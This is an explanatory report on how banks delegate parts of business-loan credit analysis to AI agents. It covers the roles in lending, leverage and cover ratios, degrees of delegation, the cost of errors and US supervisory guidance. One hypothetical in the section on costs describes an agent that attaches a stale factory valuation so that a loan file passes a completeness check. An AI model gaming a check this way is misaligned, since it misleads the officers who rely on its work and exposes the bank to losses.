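# Delegating credit analysis to AI agents in bank lending

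## How a bank decides on a business loan

Credit analysis is how a bank judges whether a borrower can repay a loan and how much the bank stands to lose if it cannot. When the borrower is a company, much of this work consists of reading accounts, forecasts, contracts and valuations, calculating ratios, and writing an internal paper that sets out the case for or against the loan. Banks have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools such as document search and databases to carry out tasks with several steps. People still decide whether to lend. What a bank can sensibly delegate depends on what each person in the process does and how much the others rely on that work.

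Two supervisory texts describe the process. The Basel Committee, an international committee of banking supervisors, published *Principles for the management of credit risk* (2025), which restates guidelines from 2000 with only limited technical amendments, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BCBS updates principles for the management of credit risk* (2025). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives more practical detail in its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026). The handbook replaces a 1998 booklet, according to the OCC's bulletin *Credit Risk* (2026). Both texts give banks considerable freedom to divide the work, so the job titles below vary from bank to bank.

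### From request to release of funds

A hypothetical maker of industrial pumps earns €10m a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Lenders use EBITDA as a rough measure of what a business earns before it pays them and the tax office. The company already has €20m of debt and asks its bank for another €10m, repayable over five years, for a second production hall.

The request goes to the relationship manager (called a loan officer or account officer at some banks), who looks after the company as a customer. The relationship manager finds out what the money is for, collects the accounts and forecasts, and discusses the amount and terms the company wants. The manager usually wants the loan to go ahead and may have a financial reason to, since some banks pay loan officers partly by the volume they bring in. The OCC warns that paying for volume without regard to credit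 quality can lead loan officers to compromise on quality to reach their goals.

A credit analyst then works out whether the company can meet the payments on the debt. The analyst starts by spreading the accounts, which means copying them into the bank's standard format so that the bank can calculate ratios and compare them across years and companies. The analyst then turns to the forecasts and checks how they would change if sales fell or interest rates rose. The Basel Committee wants a qualified analyst, with expertise that matches the size and complexity of the loan, to examine every proposal.

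Out of this comes the credit memorandum, the internal paper that describes the borrower, analyses the risk and recommends a decision. The people who decide on the loan may know the company only from this paper, which gives whoever drafts it a good deal of influence over the outcome. The Basel Committee lists what a bank should consider and document before it approves a credit:

- the purpose of the loan and the source of repayment;
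- the borrower's present risks, and how sensitive they are to the economy and to markets;
- its repayment history and its capacity to repay under various scenarios;
- for a company, its business expertise, the state of its sector and its position there;
- the proposed terms, including covenants;
- the adequacy of any collateral or guarantee, and whether the bank could enforce it.

A covenant is a promise the borrower makes in the loan contract, such as to keep debt below a stated multiple of earnings. Banks use covenants to define when they may stop lending or demand early repayment.

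*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes the file used in corporate lending at Erste Bank in Austria. It holds customer information, financial statements, collateral details, risk assessments and comments from the account manager, who prepares most of it. Voboril calls this file a "loan application", though the bank's own staff write it. The account manager also has to know which lending policies apply. The group's corporate lending policy alone has 90 numbered paragraphs and seven annexes, and refers to 38 other documents. Voboril checked real files and found that staff do overlook requirements.

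The memorandum next goes to a credit officer on the risk side of the bank, whose job is to challenge it. The officer asks whether the forecasts are believable and whether the case relies on the value of the buildings because the cash flow is thin. The Basel Committee says that collateral cannot replace a proper assessment of the borrower, partly because whatever ruins the borrower may also lower the value of the collateral. The credit officer also sets or confirms the risk grade, which is the bank's internal rating of the loan. Whoever does this should be independent of the people who brought in the loan.

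A credit officer may be able to approve a small loan alone. The pump maker's request goes on to the credit committee, a group of bank staff with authority to approve, change or refuse loans above a set size or risk. It might approve the €10m as proposed, or offer €8m with an extra covenant, or decline. (The OCC often uses "credit committee" for a committee of the board of directors, which oversees credit risk as a whole and votes only on the largest loans.)

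If the committee approves, loan operations takes over. Before closing, staff confirm key figures such as debt service cover and check that the contract matches the terms the committee approved. At closing, the parties sign and in most cases the bank pays out the money. Staff then book the loan by entering it in the bank's systems, securing the bank's claim on the collateral, and recording any policy exceptions and the covenants to be tested later. Banks have lost money by doing this work badly. The OCC mentions missing signatures, improper payouts and claims on collateral that staff failed to register or renew correctly.

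### The figures behind the decision

The bank's decision on the pump maker depends heavily on two ratios. Leverage is total debt divided by EBITDA. Debt service cover is the cash available for debt payments divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. Tax and maintenance spending take €1.5m of the company's €10m EBITDA, which leaves €8.5m for debt payments. Payments on the old and new debt total €6.8m a year.

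| Measure | Calculation | Result with the new loan | The bank's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | (€20m + €10m) / €10m | 3.0 | at most 3.5 |
| Debt service cover | €8.5m / €6.8m | 1.25 | at least 1.20 |

The loan passes both tests, but with much less room on cover than on leverage. EBITDA could fall by about 14%, to €8.57m, before leverage reached its limit of 3.5. Cover would reach its limit of 1.20 if cash fell by only 4%, or €0.34m, to €8.16m. An analyst who understated maintenance spending by €0.4m would report cover of 1.25 when the true figure was 1.19.

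At 1.19 the bank could still lend, but only with a policy exception, a departure from its lending policy that staff must document and someone with the right authority must approve. Exceptions are ordinary, and the OCC tells examiners not to criticise a loan merely because it has one. If a bank has no exceptions, the OCC says its policy may be too loose or too vague. However, a large number of unnoticed exceptions points to errors, miscalculations or failed reviews. The mistake over maintenance spending would produce an unnoticed exception.

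A loan that passes every test can still be risky. The OCC gives the example of a car loan to a borrower whose credit score is near the bank's minimum, for an amount near the maximum share of the car's value that the bank will lend. Both figures are within policy, but the combination is riskier than either figure suggests. Supervisors call this risk layering, and it doesn't show up in a list of passed tests.

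Leverage and cover describe the company. To set prices and reserves, and to compare one loan with another, the bank also needs an estimate of loss. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay as agreed within a stated period, usually a year. Loss given default is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if this happens, after it has sold the collateral and collected what it can. The exposure is the amount at risk at that moment. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

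expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

For a €1m loan with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss given default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × €1m = €8,000 a year. This is an average over many similar loans. On any one of them, the bank loses either nothing or about €400,000 in a given year. The Basel Committee wants banks to make provisions for expected losses and to hold capital against unexpected ones. Banks also include expected loss in the interest margin they charge.

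A second person can check some of these measures much more easily than others. Anyone with the accounts can recalculate leverage, though two analysts may disagree about what counts as debt. A probability of default is harder to check. If the pump maker survives the year, the bank learns almost nothing about whether 2% was the right number, so it needs the record of many borrowers to find out.

### Who may approve, and who checks

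Delegated lending authority is the written limit up to which a named person or committee may approve credit on the bank's behalf. Suppose the pump maker's bank lets a senior credit officer approve loans of up to €5m alone. A request for €10m must go to the committee, however strong the company looks. The OCC describes tiers of authority in which policy exceptions, a weak risk rating or the borrower's history also send a loan to a higher tier. The board of directors generally reviews any commercial loan large enough to hurt the bank if the borrower defaults.

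Banks mix individual and committee authority because each has a weakness. A single approver is quick and clearly accountable, but may lack the knowledge or ethics that their approval limit requires. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but it works more slowly and leaves each member less accountable. The Basel Committee asks for an audit trail that names the people or committees who gave input and those who made the decision.

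Banks also separate the power to approve a loan from the power to pay it out. According to the OCC, banks have suffered losses that this separation would have prevented. Staff who release funds or make accounting entries typically do not report to lending managers. The Basel Committee wants the same independence for anyone who wires money, keeps key documents or enters credit limits in the computer system. If a small bank has too few staff to separate these duties fully, examiners look for other controls that catch mistakes afterwards.

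Banks differ more over how to separate sales from risk approval. The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which are in force, cover the governance of lending in the EU. One passage, which the Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making* reproduces, calls for controls that keep credit decisions objective and deal with conflicts of interest. When the EBA consulted on a draft, one respondent objected, in a *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, that the text seemed to involve the risk function in individual credit decisions. The respondent wrote that in some banks this function helps to set credit policy but has no mandate to decide on individual loans. "Independent risk approval" can therefore mean that the risk function votes on every large loan, as it does at the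 pump maker's bank, or that it only helps to set the rules for lending.

Bankers call the wider arrangement the three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk, meaning the relationship managers and, in many banks, the analysts who work beside them. The second is an independent risk function, which here includes the credit officers. The third is internal audit, which samples loan files and tests whether everyone else followed policy and the law. Many banks also have a credit review team that re-examines loans and their grades, and the OCC keeps this work separate from internal audit so that the auditors can examine the review team too. The arrangement depends on each line doing some work of its own. If the credit officer signs off on the analyst's cash figure without checking it, the bank is relying on a single analysis.

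### Scores, rules, drafts and agents

Software has long had a part in lending, and people now use "AI" for several kinds of it that do quite different things.

A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to default. A statistical model calculates it from the records of past borrowers. A person or another system must then use the score to decide whether to approve the loan.

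A rule-based system can approve or refuse a loan automatically. It compares an application with fixed criteria, such as a minimum score and a maximum amount, and sorts it into one of four groups that the OCC lists: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Recommended cases generally go to a member of staff. Banks use such systems mostly for credit cards, car loans and small business loans, where thousands of applications look much alike. Loans to larger companies vary more, and a single one can be big enough to matter to the bank's finances.

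An analyst can use a language model to draft text. The analyst might paste in the pump maker's accounts and ask for a paragraph on its cash position. The analyst chooses what material to supply and decides whether to use the draft.

An AI agent chooses some of the intermediate steps itself. It searches for a document, reads it, runs a calculation and, depending on the result, looks for something else. Voboril built a modest example at Erste Bank using Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic. The agent works through the 90 paragraphs of the lending policy and turns those that concern the content of a loan file into structured rules. For each paragraph, it can use tools to list the policy's sections, read another paragraph, open a sample file, look up Austrian thresholds or consult the bank's 16 predefined policy exceptions before saving the rule. In a second stage, the system compares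 a loan file with each rule and returns a reasoned verdict, such as "compliant" or "missing information". Voboril describes an agent in both stages but lists tools only for the rule extraction. The second stage is closer to a language model that answers one fixed question at a time.

Neither stage can approve a loan, and for a bank considering delegation this matters more than how sophisticated the software is. Analytical tasks, such as spreading the accounts, calculating cover and drafting the section on risks, inform a lending decision without binding the bank. Executive tasks, such as approving the pump maker's loan, issuing the offer or releasing the €10m, bind the bank or change its exposure. A simple rule system that approves credit cards performs an executive task thousands of times a day, while an agent that writes an entire credit memorandum performs an analytical one. If the bank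 connected that agent to its payment system, the agent could perform executive tasks too, with no change to its model.

Some tasks are hard to classify as either analysis or an act that commits the bank. Entering an approved limit into the bank's systems looks clerical, but it changes how much the borrower can draw, so the Basel Committee has good reason to class it with wiring money. A company that receives an email mentioning an interest rate may read it as an offer. A risk grade counts as analysis because it doesn't commit the bank to anything, but in a bank with several levels of approval authority it helps determine who may approve the loan.

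## Deciding which tasks to hand to an agent

Several banks now use AI agents in corporate lending, and many of them have started with the analysis for the credit memorandum. Drafting the memorandum takes skilled staff a lot of time, and a draft doesn't commit the bank to anything. The banks have published much less about how often the drafts are wrong, which a bank needs to know before it delegates more.

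### What banks have done so far

Deutsche Bank uses agents to help draft analyses for its credit officers. Its chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, described the work in an interview in *The future is agentic*, a McKinsey article on how banks could use groups of agents to review corporate loans. Chromik thinks agents can support almost any part of a credit review that involves drafting, because drafting relies on a core set of data, recurs often and takes up much of the effort. The bank first considered using them for financial analysis and for assessing business model risk, the danger that a company's way of making money stops working. Chromik says clients get answers sooner, drafts are more consistent and officers can spend their time where their judgement matters, but he gives no figures and calls it "early days".

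Roux, who runs information technology for Deutsche Bank's investment bank, sounds more cautious than Chromik. Roux told Reuters that the bank gives routine work to simpler models and is wary of using AI for everything, according to *Deutsche Bank Points to Proven Returns on AI Investments* from PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and banking. PYMNTS also reports that the bank is still developing tools to extract and analyse financial data automatically. Both accounts may be accurate, since Chromik and Roux work in different parts of the bank.

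McKinsey's article gives one measured result, from a financial institution it doesn't name. There, a group of agents drafts the assessment of a corporate client's financial risk. The draft covers profit, cash flow and the balance sheet and compares them with those of similar companies. The agents also flag missing information and departures from policy. A credit officer must review the draft and edit it where necessary before it becomes final. According to McKinsey, the institution halved the time it spends on these analyses. The saving on a whole loan would be smaller, because the analysis is only part of the work. If it took a third of the time spent on a file, halving it would save a sixth.

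McKinsey also puts the productivity gain from such systems at 40% to 80% per use. The figure comes from the consultancy's own client work, which it has an interest in selling more of. EY, another consultancy, reports in *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) that an unnamed global bank used AI to make its document review faster, more accurate and more consistent.

DBS, the largest bank in Singapore, has a larger system in live use. After a pilot with 150 staff, it gave agents to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents read annual reports, industry research and internal records and write a first draft of the credit memorandum. Staff can ask the agents for more research and add what they know about the client. Rojan (2026) reports in IBS Intelligence that the system handles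 large and mid-sized corporate clients. A credit manager makes the final decision, according to an interview with the bank's chief executive in The Business Times' *CEO Tan Shu Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*.

DBS says that credit memoranda and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, and it has a target of cutting this by at least 30%. For a manager who spends 40% of the week on this work, a 30% cut would free 12% of the week, or a little over half a working day.

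Customers Bank (2026), a regional lender in Pennsylvania, announced in April 2026 that it would work with OpenAI on AI that collects documents, prepares credit memoranda and legal documents, and monitors loans after closing. Bankers would concentrate on structuring the deals, but the bank did not say who would approve them. In October, PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reported that a pilot had closed "select" commercial loans in a week and that the bank was extending the process. A sponsored interview, Commercial Observer's *Executive Spotlight* (2026), described a nationwide rollout of the bank's AI underwriting system a few weeks later.

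Spain's Santander says it has more than 280 "process automation agents" in production, in areas including credit, fraud and customer identity checks. It doesn't specify which credit tasks they perform or who decides on the loans.

In Australia, Westpac's business bank first used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, to inform decisions on credit applications. In October 2025, a Westpac executive named credit memoranda and annual reviews among the tasks AI could improve in future, according to iTnews' *Westpac looks to broad AI integration within the business bank*. The executive did not explain how the bank divides decisions between people and software. The AI agents Westpac already uses are in consumer lending, where they process payslips from applicants for home loans and credit cards, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*.

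Two North American banks have given agents narrower jobs. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses them for compliance reviews of small-business loans partly guaranteed by the Small Business Administration, a US agency. A review that took eight to ten hours now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). TD's first agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, as Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. Both jobs prepare a file for a decision, and staff could check the agent's work by repeating it.

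### Reasons to doubt the figures

In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers of the trade publication Risk.net to take claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", citing the lack of a clear definition and of a way to gauge the return on investment. Both problems affect the deployments above.

Counts of agents mean very little without a definition of "agent". DBS staff created 10,000 personal agents within a few months, and the chief executive's agent gathers banking news. Santander counts 280 agents across a much larger group. Accounts of the DBS credit system also differ. The Business Times reports as many as 70 agents, while finews.asia describes agents that perform more than 70 tasks.

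The return is also hard to measure. When Customers Bank set its seven-day goal in April, Banking Dive put the usual time to close a commercial loan at 30 to 45 days. By October the bank was comparing its pilot with a typical 30 to 60 days, which makes the same seven days look better. The bank also chose the loans for the pilot, and a simple loan with complete documents might have closed quickly anyway. Its total of 76,000 hours saved comes from employees' own estimates. The bank values the new process at more than $15 million of "annualized capacity", but capacity becomes profit only if the bank uses it to make more or better loans, or spends less on staff.

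Santander reports €35 million of "business value" from AI in the first quarter of 2026, through extra revenue and lower costs. This figure covers all uses of AI across the group, so it doesn't show whether agents help in credit. Santander also publishes an error rate of below 1%, but that is for card fraud claims in Brazil. In lending, banks mostly report time saved. A bank that halves the time an analysis takes may be better or worse off, depending on how the change affects mistakes.

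Adoption also looks less advanced across the industry than among the banks that publicise it. Experian, which sells credit data and software to lenders, surveyed lenders in Australia. Broker Daily's *AI adoption is surging, but are lenders' data systems ready?* reports that 72% of respondents called their organisation early or emerging in its use of AI for fraud and credit underwriting, and 11% said AI was widely implemented across underwriting. These answers cover AI in general, so the share that relies on agents may well be smaller. *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending*, by the analyst firm Forrester, finds that early uses of agents in lending are concentrated in middle- and back-office work.

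PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) warns that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memoranda, often without updating their own rules. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that, besides considering an agent's capabilities, a bank has to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

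### Four degrees of delegation

"The bank uses an agent for credit" could mean that the agent writes a paragraph or that it sends out the money. Banks have no standard scale of delegation, but four levels cover most of what an agent might do.

| Degree | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Prepares material that a person edits and adopts | Writes the section on the pump maker's cash flow |
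| Recommend | Proposes a choice, which a person then makes | Proposes a loan of €8m with an extra covenant |
| Decide within limits | Makes the choice itself if the case meets written conditions, and passes other cases to a person | Renews a €20,000 overdraft for a customer who meets every condition |
| Execute | Carries out a choice in the bank's systems or with the customer | Sends the pump maker's offer or releases the €10m |

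An agent that drafts a whole credit memorandum also proposes a decision, because the memorandum ends with a recommendation. According to The Business Times, DBS's agents can now recommend a loan amount. DBS calls the result a draft, and a credit manager reviews it, but the manager starts from a figure that the agent chose. A bank that wants its agent only to draft could have it leave the recommendation blank until the analyst has read the rest.

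Recommendations can also reach people well before the credit committee meets. McKinsey's *Creating value through agentic-enabled capital origination* describes banks that build guidance on risk and capital into the software relationship managers use to arrange loans. This could stop a manager from promising terms the bank would later refuse. It could also show a manager who wants the deal approved which version is most likely to pass.

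The degrees aren't strictly ordered. An agent can execute without deciding, as when it sends an offer after the committee has approved every word, or decide without executing, as when it approves small overdrafts but can't change a credit limit. Letting an agent do both calls for the most caution, because it removes the last point at which a person could stop a mistake. Banks already separate approval from payment among their staff for this reason, and an agent that does both would undo that separation even if each permission looked harmless when the bank granted it.

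### Rating the tasks

A bank can decide how far to delegate each task by asking how easily a second person could check the output, whether the bank could undo a mistake, how much money the task involves, and how much it depends on knowledge nobody has written down. For example, the relationship manager may know that the pump maker's founder wants to retire, or that the company's biggest customer has been complaining about late deliveries, but an agent that reads only the file will miss both.

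The ratings below are judgements for a loan about the size of the pump maker's. The law may set a lower limit for some tasks.

| Task | Easy to check? | Can the bank undo it? | Money it moves | Unwritten knowledge | Furthest sensible degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request missing documents | Yes, from a list | Yes | None | Little | Execute |
| Spread the accounts and calculate ratios | Yes, from the accounts | Yes, before approval | None directly | Some | Draft |
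| Compare the file with policy | Partly, as a missed rule leaves no trace | Yes, before approval | None directly | Some | Recommend |
| Assess the business and its forecasts | No | Yes, before approval | None directly | Much | Draft |
| Assign the risk grade | No, for a single loan | Yes, before approval | None directly | Some | Recommend |
| Set the terms and price | Partly | Only before the offer | Sets the return on the loan | Much | Recommend |
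| Approve the loan | No | Only before the offer | The whole loan | Much | Recommend |
| Send the offer | Yes, from the approved terms | Rarely | The whole loan | Little | Draft |
| Release the funds | Yes, from the contract | Rarely | The whole loan | Little | Draft |
| Test covenants after closing | Yes, from new accounts | Usually | None directly | Some | Recommend |

The last column depends mainly on the worst rating in each row, because an average would be misleading. Releasing the funds is easy to check and needs little unwritten knowledge, but €10m sent to the wrong account may never be recovered. Because checking is easy, the bank loses very little by having an agent prepare the payment and a person compare it with the contract and send it.

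An agent's assessment of the pump maker's forecasts is easy to reverse, because the bank can discard a bad draft, but it is hard to check. A credit officer who reads a fluent paragraph about growing demand for industrial pumps can't tell from the paragraph whether it is right. To find out, the officer would have to look at the order book, talk to the company and repeat much of the analysis. Having a person review every draft therefore protects the bank well on the ratios but much less on the forecasts. This is why the table stops at "draft" for the forecasts, and why the analyst should add to the agent's text rather than merely approve it.

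"None directly" also needs some care. In the earlier example, no money moves when an analyst enters too low a figure for the pump maker's maintenance spending, but €10m later moves because of that figure if nobody checks it. A bank should rate an analytical task partly by how many later steps use its result without a further check.

Banks may be able to record some of the unwritten knowledge. Chromik says that Deutsche Bank's system captures insights from experienced credit officers, and DBS makes a similar claim about its own system. Westpac found that its AI tools exposed passages in its documents that were ambiguous or contradicted each other, which the bank can then fix. These efforts should help with general knowledge, such as how to treat a one-off cost in the accounts. They are less likely to help with what a relationship manager heard from the pump maker last week, unless the manager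 regularly writes such things down.

### Three tiers of loans

The table rates tasks within one loan. Banks also have to sort loans by complexity and risk, and McKinsey proposes three tiers. In the simplest, lowest-risk cases, agents handle the process and the customer gets an instant decision. In moderately complex cases, AI prepares the analysis and credit officers "intervene selectively". The most complex and riskiest cases stay mostly manual, though agents can still do repetitive work and make sure decision-makers have accurate information.

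The automatic tier is older than AI agents. ING uses machine-learning models to approve some loans instantly, according to FF News, and rule-based systems have long done the same for credit cards. An agent might add the ability to read documents that these systems can't handle, such as a small company's unaudited accounts. Even then, the bank could have the agent only extract the figures and use fixed rules to make the decision. Staff can read the rules and test them one by one, which is hard to do with a language model's judgement.

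In the middle tier, much depends on who chooses the cases in which officers intervene. An agent that asks for help when it is unsure will ask only about the problems it detects. It would let the understated maintenance figure through because it would have no reason to flag it. Written triggers are safer. A trigger that sends officers every file with reported cover below 1.20 would miss the pump maker's file, which has reported cover of 1.25. A trigger at 1.30 would catch it but would also send officers more sound files. The bank can also have officers review a random sample of the remaining files to find the kinds of error that its triggers miss.

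A bank needs to sort its loans by both size and complexity. A €10m loan backed by €10m in cash at the same bank is large but simple, while a €100,000 loan to a two-year-old software company is small but complex, because the company's accounts give little indication of whether it will survive. The bank should also count everything a borrower owes it. Otherwise a company could take five small loans in the automatic tier and end up with a large debt that no officer has looked at.

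The deployments so far don't follow the three tiers very closely. DBS uses its agents for large and mid-sized companies, and the institution in McKinsey's article uses them for corporate clients. These cases have the longest memoranda, so agents can save the most time on them. The banks seem to have chosen tasks by how much drafting they involve, whereas McKinsey's scheme sorts loans by who decides. The two approaches are compatible as long as agents only draft, but they would conflict if a bank used its success with drafts for large companies to justify letting agents decide on those loans.

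### Weighing the labour saved against the errors

Whether an agent is worth using depends on the size of a mistake as well as on its frequency. Suppose an agent saves €1,000 of labour on each file. It also raises the chance of an undetected material error by one percentage point compared with an analyst who works alone. A material error is a mistake in the analysis large enough to change the approval, the risk grade or the terms. Then, for each file:

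net gain = labour saved − (added chance of an undetected error × average loss per error)

| Average loss per error | Expected cost of the added errors | Net gain with €1,000 of labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 0.01 × €50,000 = €500 | €500 |
| €100,000 | 0.01 × €100,000 = €1,000 | €0 |
| €500,000 | 0.01 × €500,000 = €5,000 | −€4,000 |

The same agent with the same error rate is worth the investment in the top row but not in the bottom row. To break even at €500,000 per error, it could add at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, or one extra error in 500 files. A bank that makes a few hundred large loans a year would struggle to measure a difference that small.

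The average loss per error is smaller than the loan, because most loans made on a faulty analysis still get repaid. The expected-loss formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose the typical error makes a borrower with a 10% probability of default look like one with 2%, and the bank sets its price for the lower risk. If it would lose 40% of the exposure in a default, it undercharges by 0.08 × 0.40, or 3.2% of the loan, in one year. That is €32,000 on a €1m loan and €320,000 on the pump maker's €10m. With one added error per hundred files, the expected cost per file is €320 for the smaller loan and €3,200 for the larger. The agent breaks even at a loan of about €3.1m.

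The agent also saves more labour on larger loans, which weakens the result but does not reverse it. A memorandum for a €10m loan takes longer to write than one for €1m, but probably not ten times as long. If the agent saved €2,000 on the pump maker's file instead of €1,000, the bank would still lose €1,200 on average by using it.

A bank can reduce the expected cost of an agent's errors by adding a check. In the case with a loss of €500,000 per error, suppose a credit officer spends €300 worth of time tracing the most important figures back to the accounts. If this catches nine in ten of the added errors, the added chance of an error falls to 0.1 percentage points and the expected cost to €500. With the check included, the agent costs €800 and saves €1,000, so it becomes worth using. The officer would have to catch at least 86% of the added errors for the bank to break even. At 80%, the total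 cost would be €1,300 and the bank would be better off without the agent. The case for using an agent on large loans therefore depends on how well people check its work and how much the check costs.

### Costs that the average leaves out

The calculation above assumes that errors are independent. Analysts do make independent errors, such as when one misreads a lease and another forgets a guarantee. But an agent can repeat a mistake in every file that has the same feature.

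If a bank processes 1,000 files a year with the agent and each error costs €50,000, it can expect about ten added errors a year, usually between four and sixteen, provided the errors are independent. They would cost around €500,000, against €1m of labour saved. Suppose the agent instead adds no errors in most years, but each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that causes an error in all 1,000 files, perhaps after an update to the underlying model. The average cost is still €500,000 a year, but the bank loses €50m in a year when the flaw occurs. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, although the second could threaten a small bank.

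Such a flaw would probably go unnoticed at first. If an agent overstated every manufacturer's cash by 5%, most of those companies would keep repaying their loans while business was good. The defaults would come together in a recession, when the bank could least afford them. Banks that use the same model might also misjudge the same borrowers at the same time.

Repeated errors are at least easier to correct. Once the bank has found the flaw, it can search for every file with the same feature and rerun the analysis. If a careless analyst had made different mistakes in different files, the bank would have to read every file to find them.

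The sum also assumes that the agent only writes. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) describes how an agent that acts inside a bank's systems may take an unexpected step towards its goal, creating a weakness that can be hard to spot at the time and can compound as the agent keeps working. For example, an agent told to complete the pump maker's file might find no current valuation of the factory and attach one from three years ago. The file then passes the completeness check, and a second agent calculates how well the collateral covers the loan, correctly except that it has been given the old value.

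The example leaves out some possible benefits of using an agent. It assumes that an agent adds errors, but an agent might also remove some. Voboril found that staff at Erste Bank overlook policy requirements in real files, and an agent doesn't get tired when reading a long document. If the agent lowers the overall chance of a material error, the objection to using it on large loans disappears, and it is worth the most on the largest loans. Faster answers may also win customers who would otherwise go elsewhere.

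Other harms are easy to overlook because they never appear as a default. If an error makes a sound company like the pump maker look weak and the bank refuses the loan, the bank loses several years of interest and the company borrows from a competing lender. With no bad loan to investigate, the bank will probably never learn of the mistake. Lost skill is also easy to overlook. Junior analysts learn what normal accounts look like by spreading hundreds of them, and some later become the credit officers who challenge other people's analysis. If agents take over that work, the bank saves money from the first year, but it may find ten years later that few of its officers can tell when a draft is wrong.

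## Checking the division of work against law and supervision

Banks are largely free to delegate the analysis of a company to an agent. None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Singapore forbids an agent to draft a credit memorandum, and the strictest ones protect individuals rather than companies. But business lending also involves individuals, because sole traders borrow in their own names and owners often guarantee their companies' debts. If the pump maker's founder guarantees €1m of the new loan, the bank has to look at the founder's own finances, and some rules that don't cover the company will apply to that part of the work.

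A bank also needs to know which rules are law and which are guidance. Courts and regulators can penalise a bank for breaking the law. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice, and its force depends on how the supervisor responds when a bank ignores it.

### The American guidance on models

US supervisors have long treated credit models as a risk in their own right, because a bad model can misjudge thousands of loans at once. In 2011 they issued guidance on how to build, validate and monitor these models. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

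The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic, and also fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A footnote then excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes steps on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the pump maker's file, the line would fall like this:

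| Part of the work | Within the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that calculates leverage and cover | No | Simple arithmetic |
| Rule that sends any loan with cover below 1.20 to a higher approver | No | Fixed rule |
| Statistical model that estimates the probability of default | Yes | Turns data into an estimate by statistical theory |
| Agent that drafts the credit memorandum | No | Generative and agentic AI |

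The exclusion depends on the technology, even where the task is the same. The guidance would apply to a statistical model that produced a default probability of 2% for the pump maker, but not to an agent that read the company's accounts and proposed the same figure.

In practice, the two kinds of system are hard to separate. If an agent overstates the cash when it spreads the accounts, the statistical model receives a wrong input and returns a wrong probability. The agencies count the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk, so a bank that validates the model properly will also examine the agent. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes auditors who already trace data from generative AI tools through credit models into the bank's reserves for expected losses.

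Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though the wording in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, in that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. All three agencies can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30bn in assets. The threshold in the 2011 text was $1bn, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

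The agencies leave controls for the excluded tools to the bank's own risk management and governance. The bank remains responsible for what its agent does, but there is no federal text on how to validate one. Other duties still apply, including those under consumer protection law and the guidance on suppliers. The supplier guidance matters because many agents run on another company's model, and the agencies are rewriting it. They published a proposal in September 2026, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), and extended the comment period in November.

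In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the agencies also promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such requests set no rules but often come before them. The agencies were still only planning the request in June, and they do not seem to have issued it by early December.

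### What American examiners ask

*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now use routine examinations to ask banks where they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. Examiners also ask about vendors and their subcontractors, client data, human oversight, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that let staff shut a system down. One source said that AI comes up in every examination. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Both articles rely on unnamed sources, but the OCC soon put similar questions in writing.

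On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so an agent that can only spread accounts falls under the term. The framework applies mostly to generative and agentic AI, which the April guidance left out, and it names credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at.

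The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal papers. This contrast is similar to the distinction between executive and analytical tasks.

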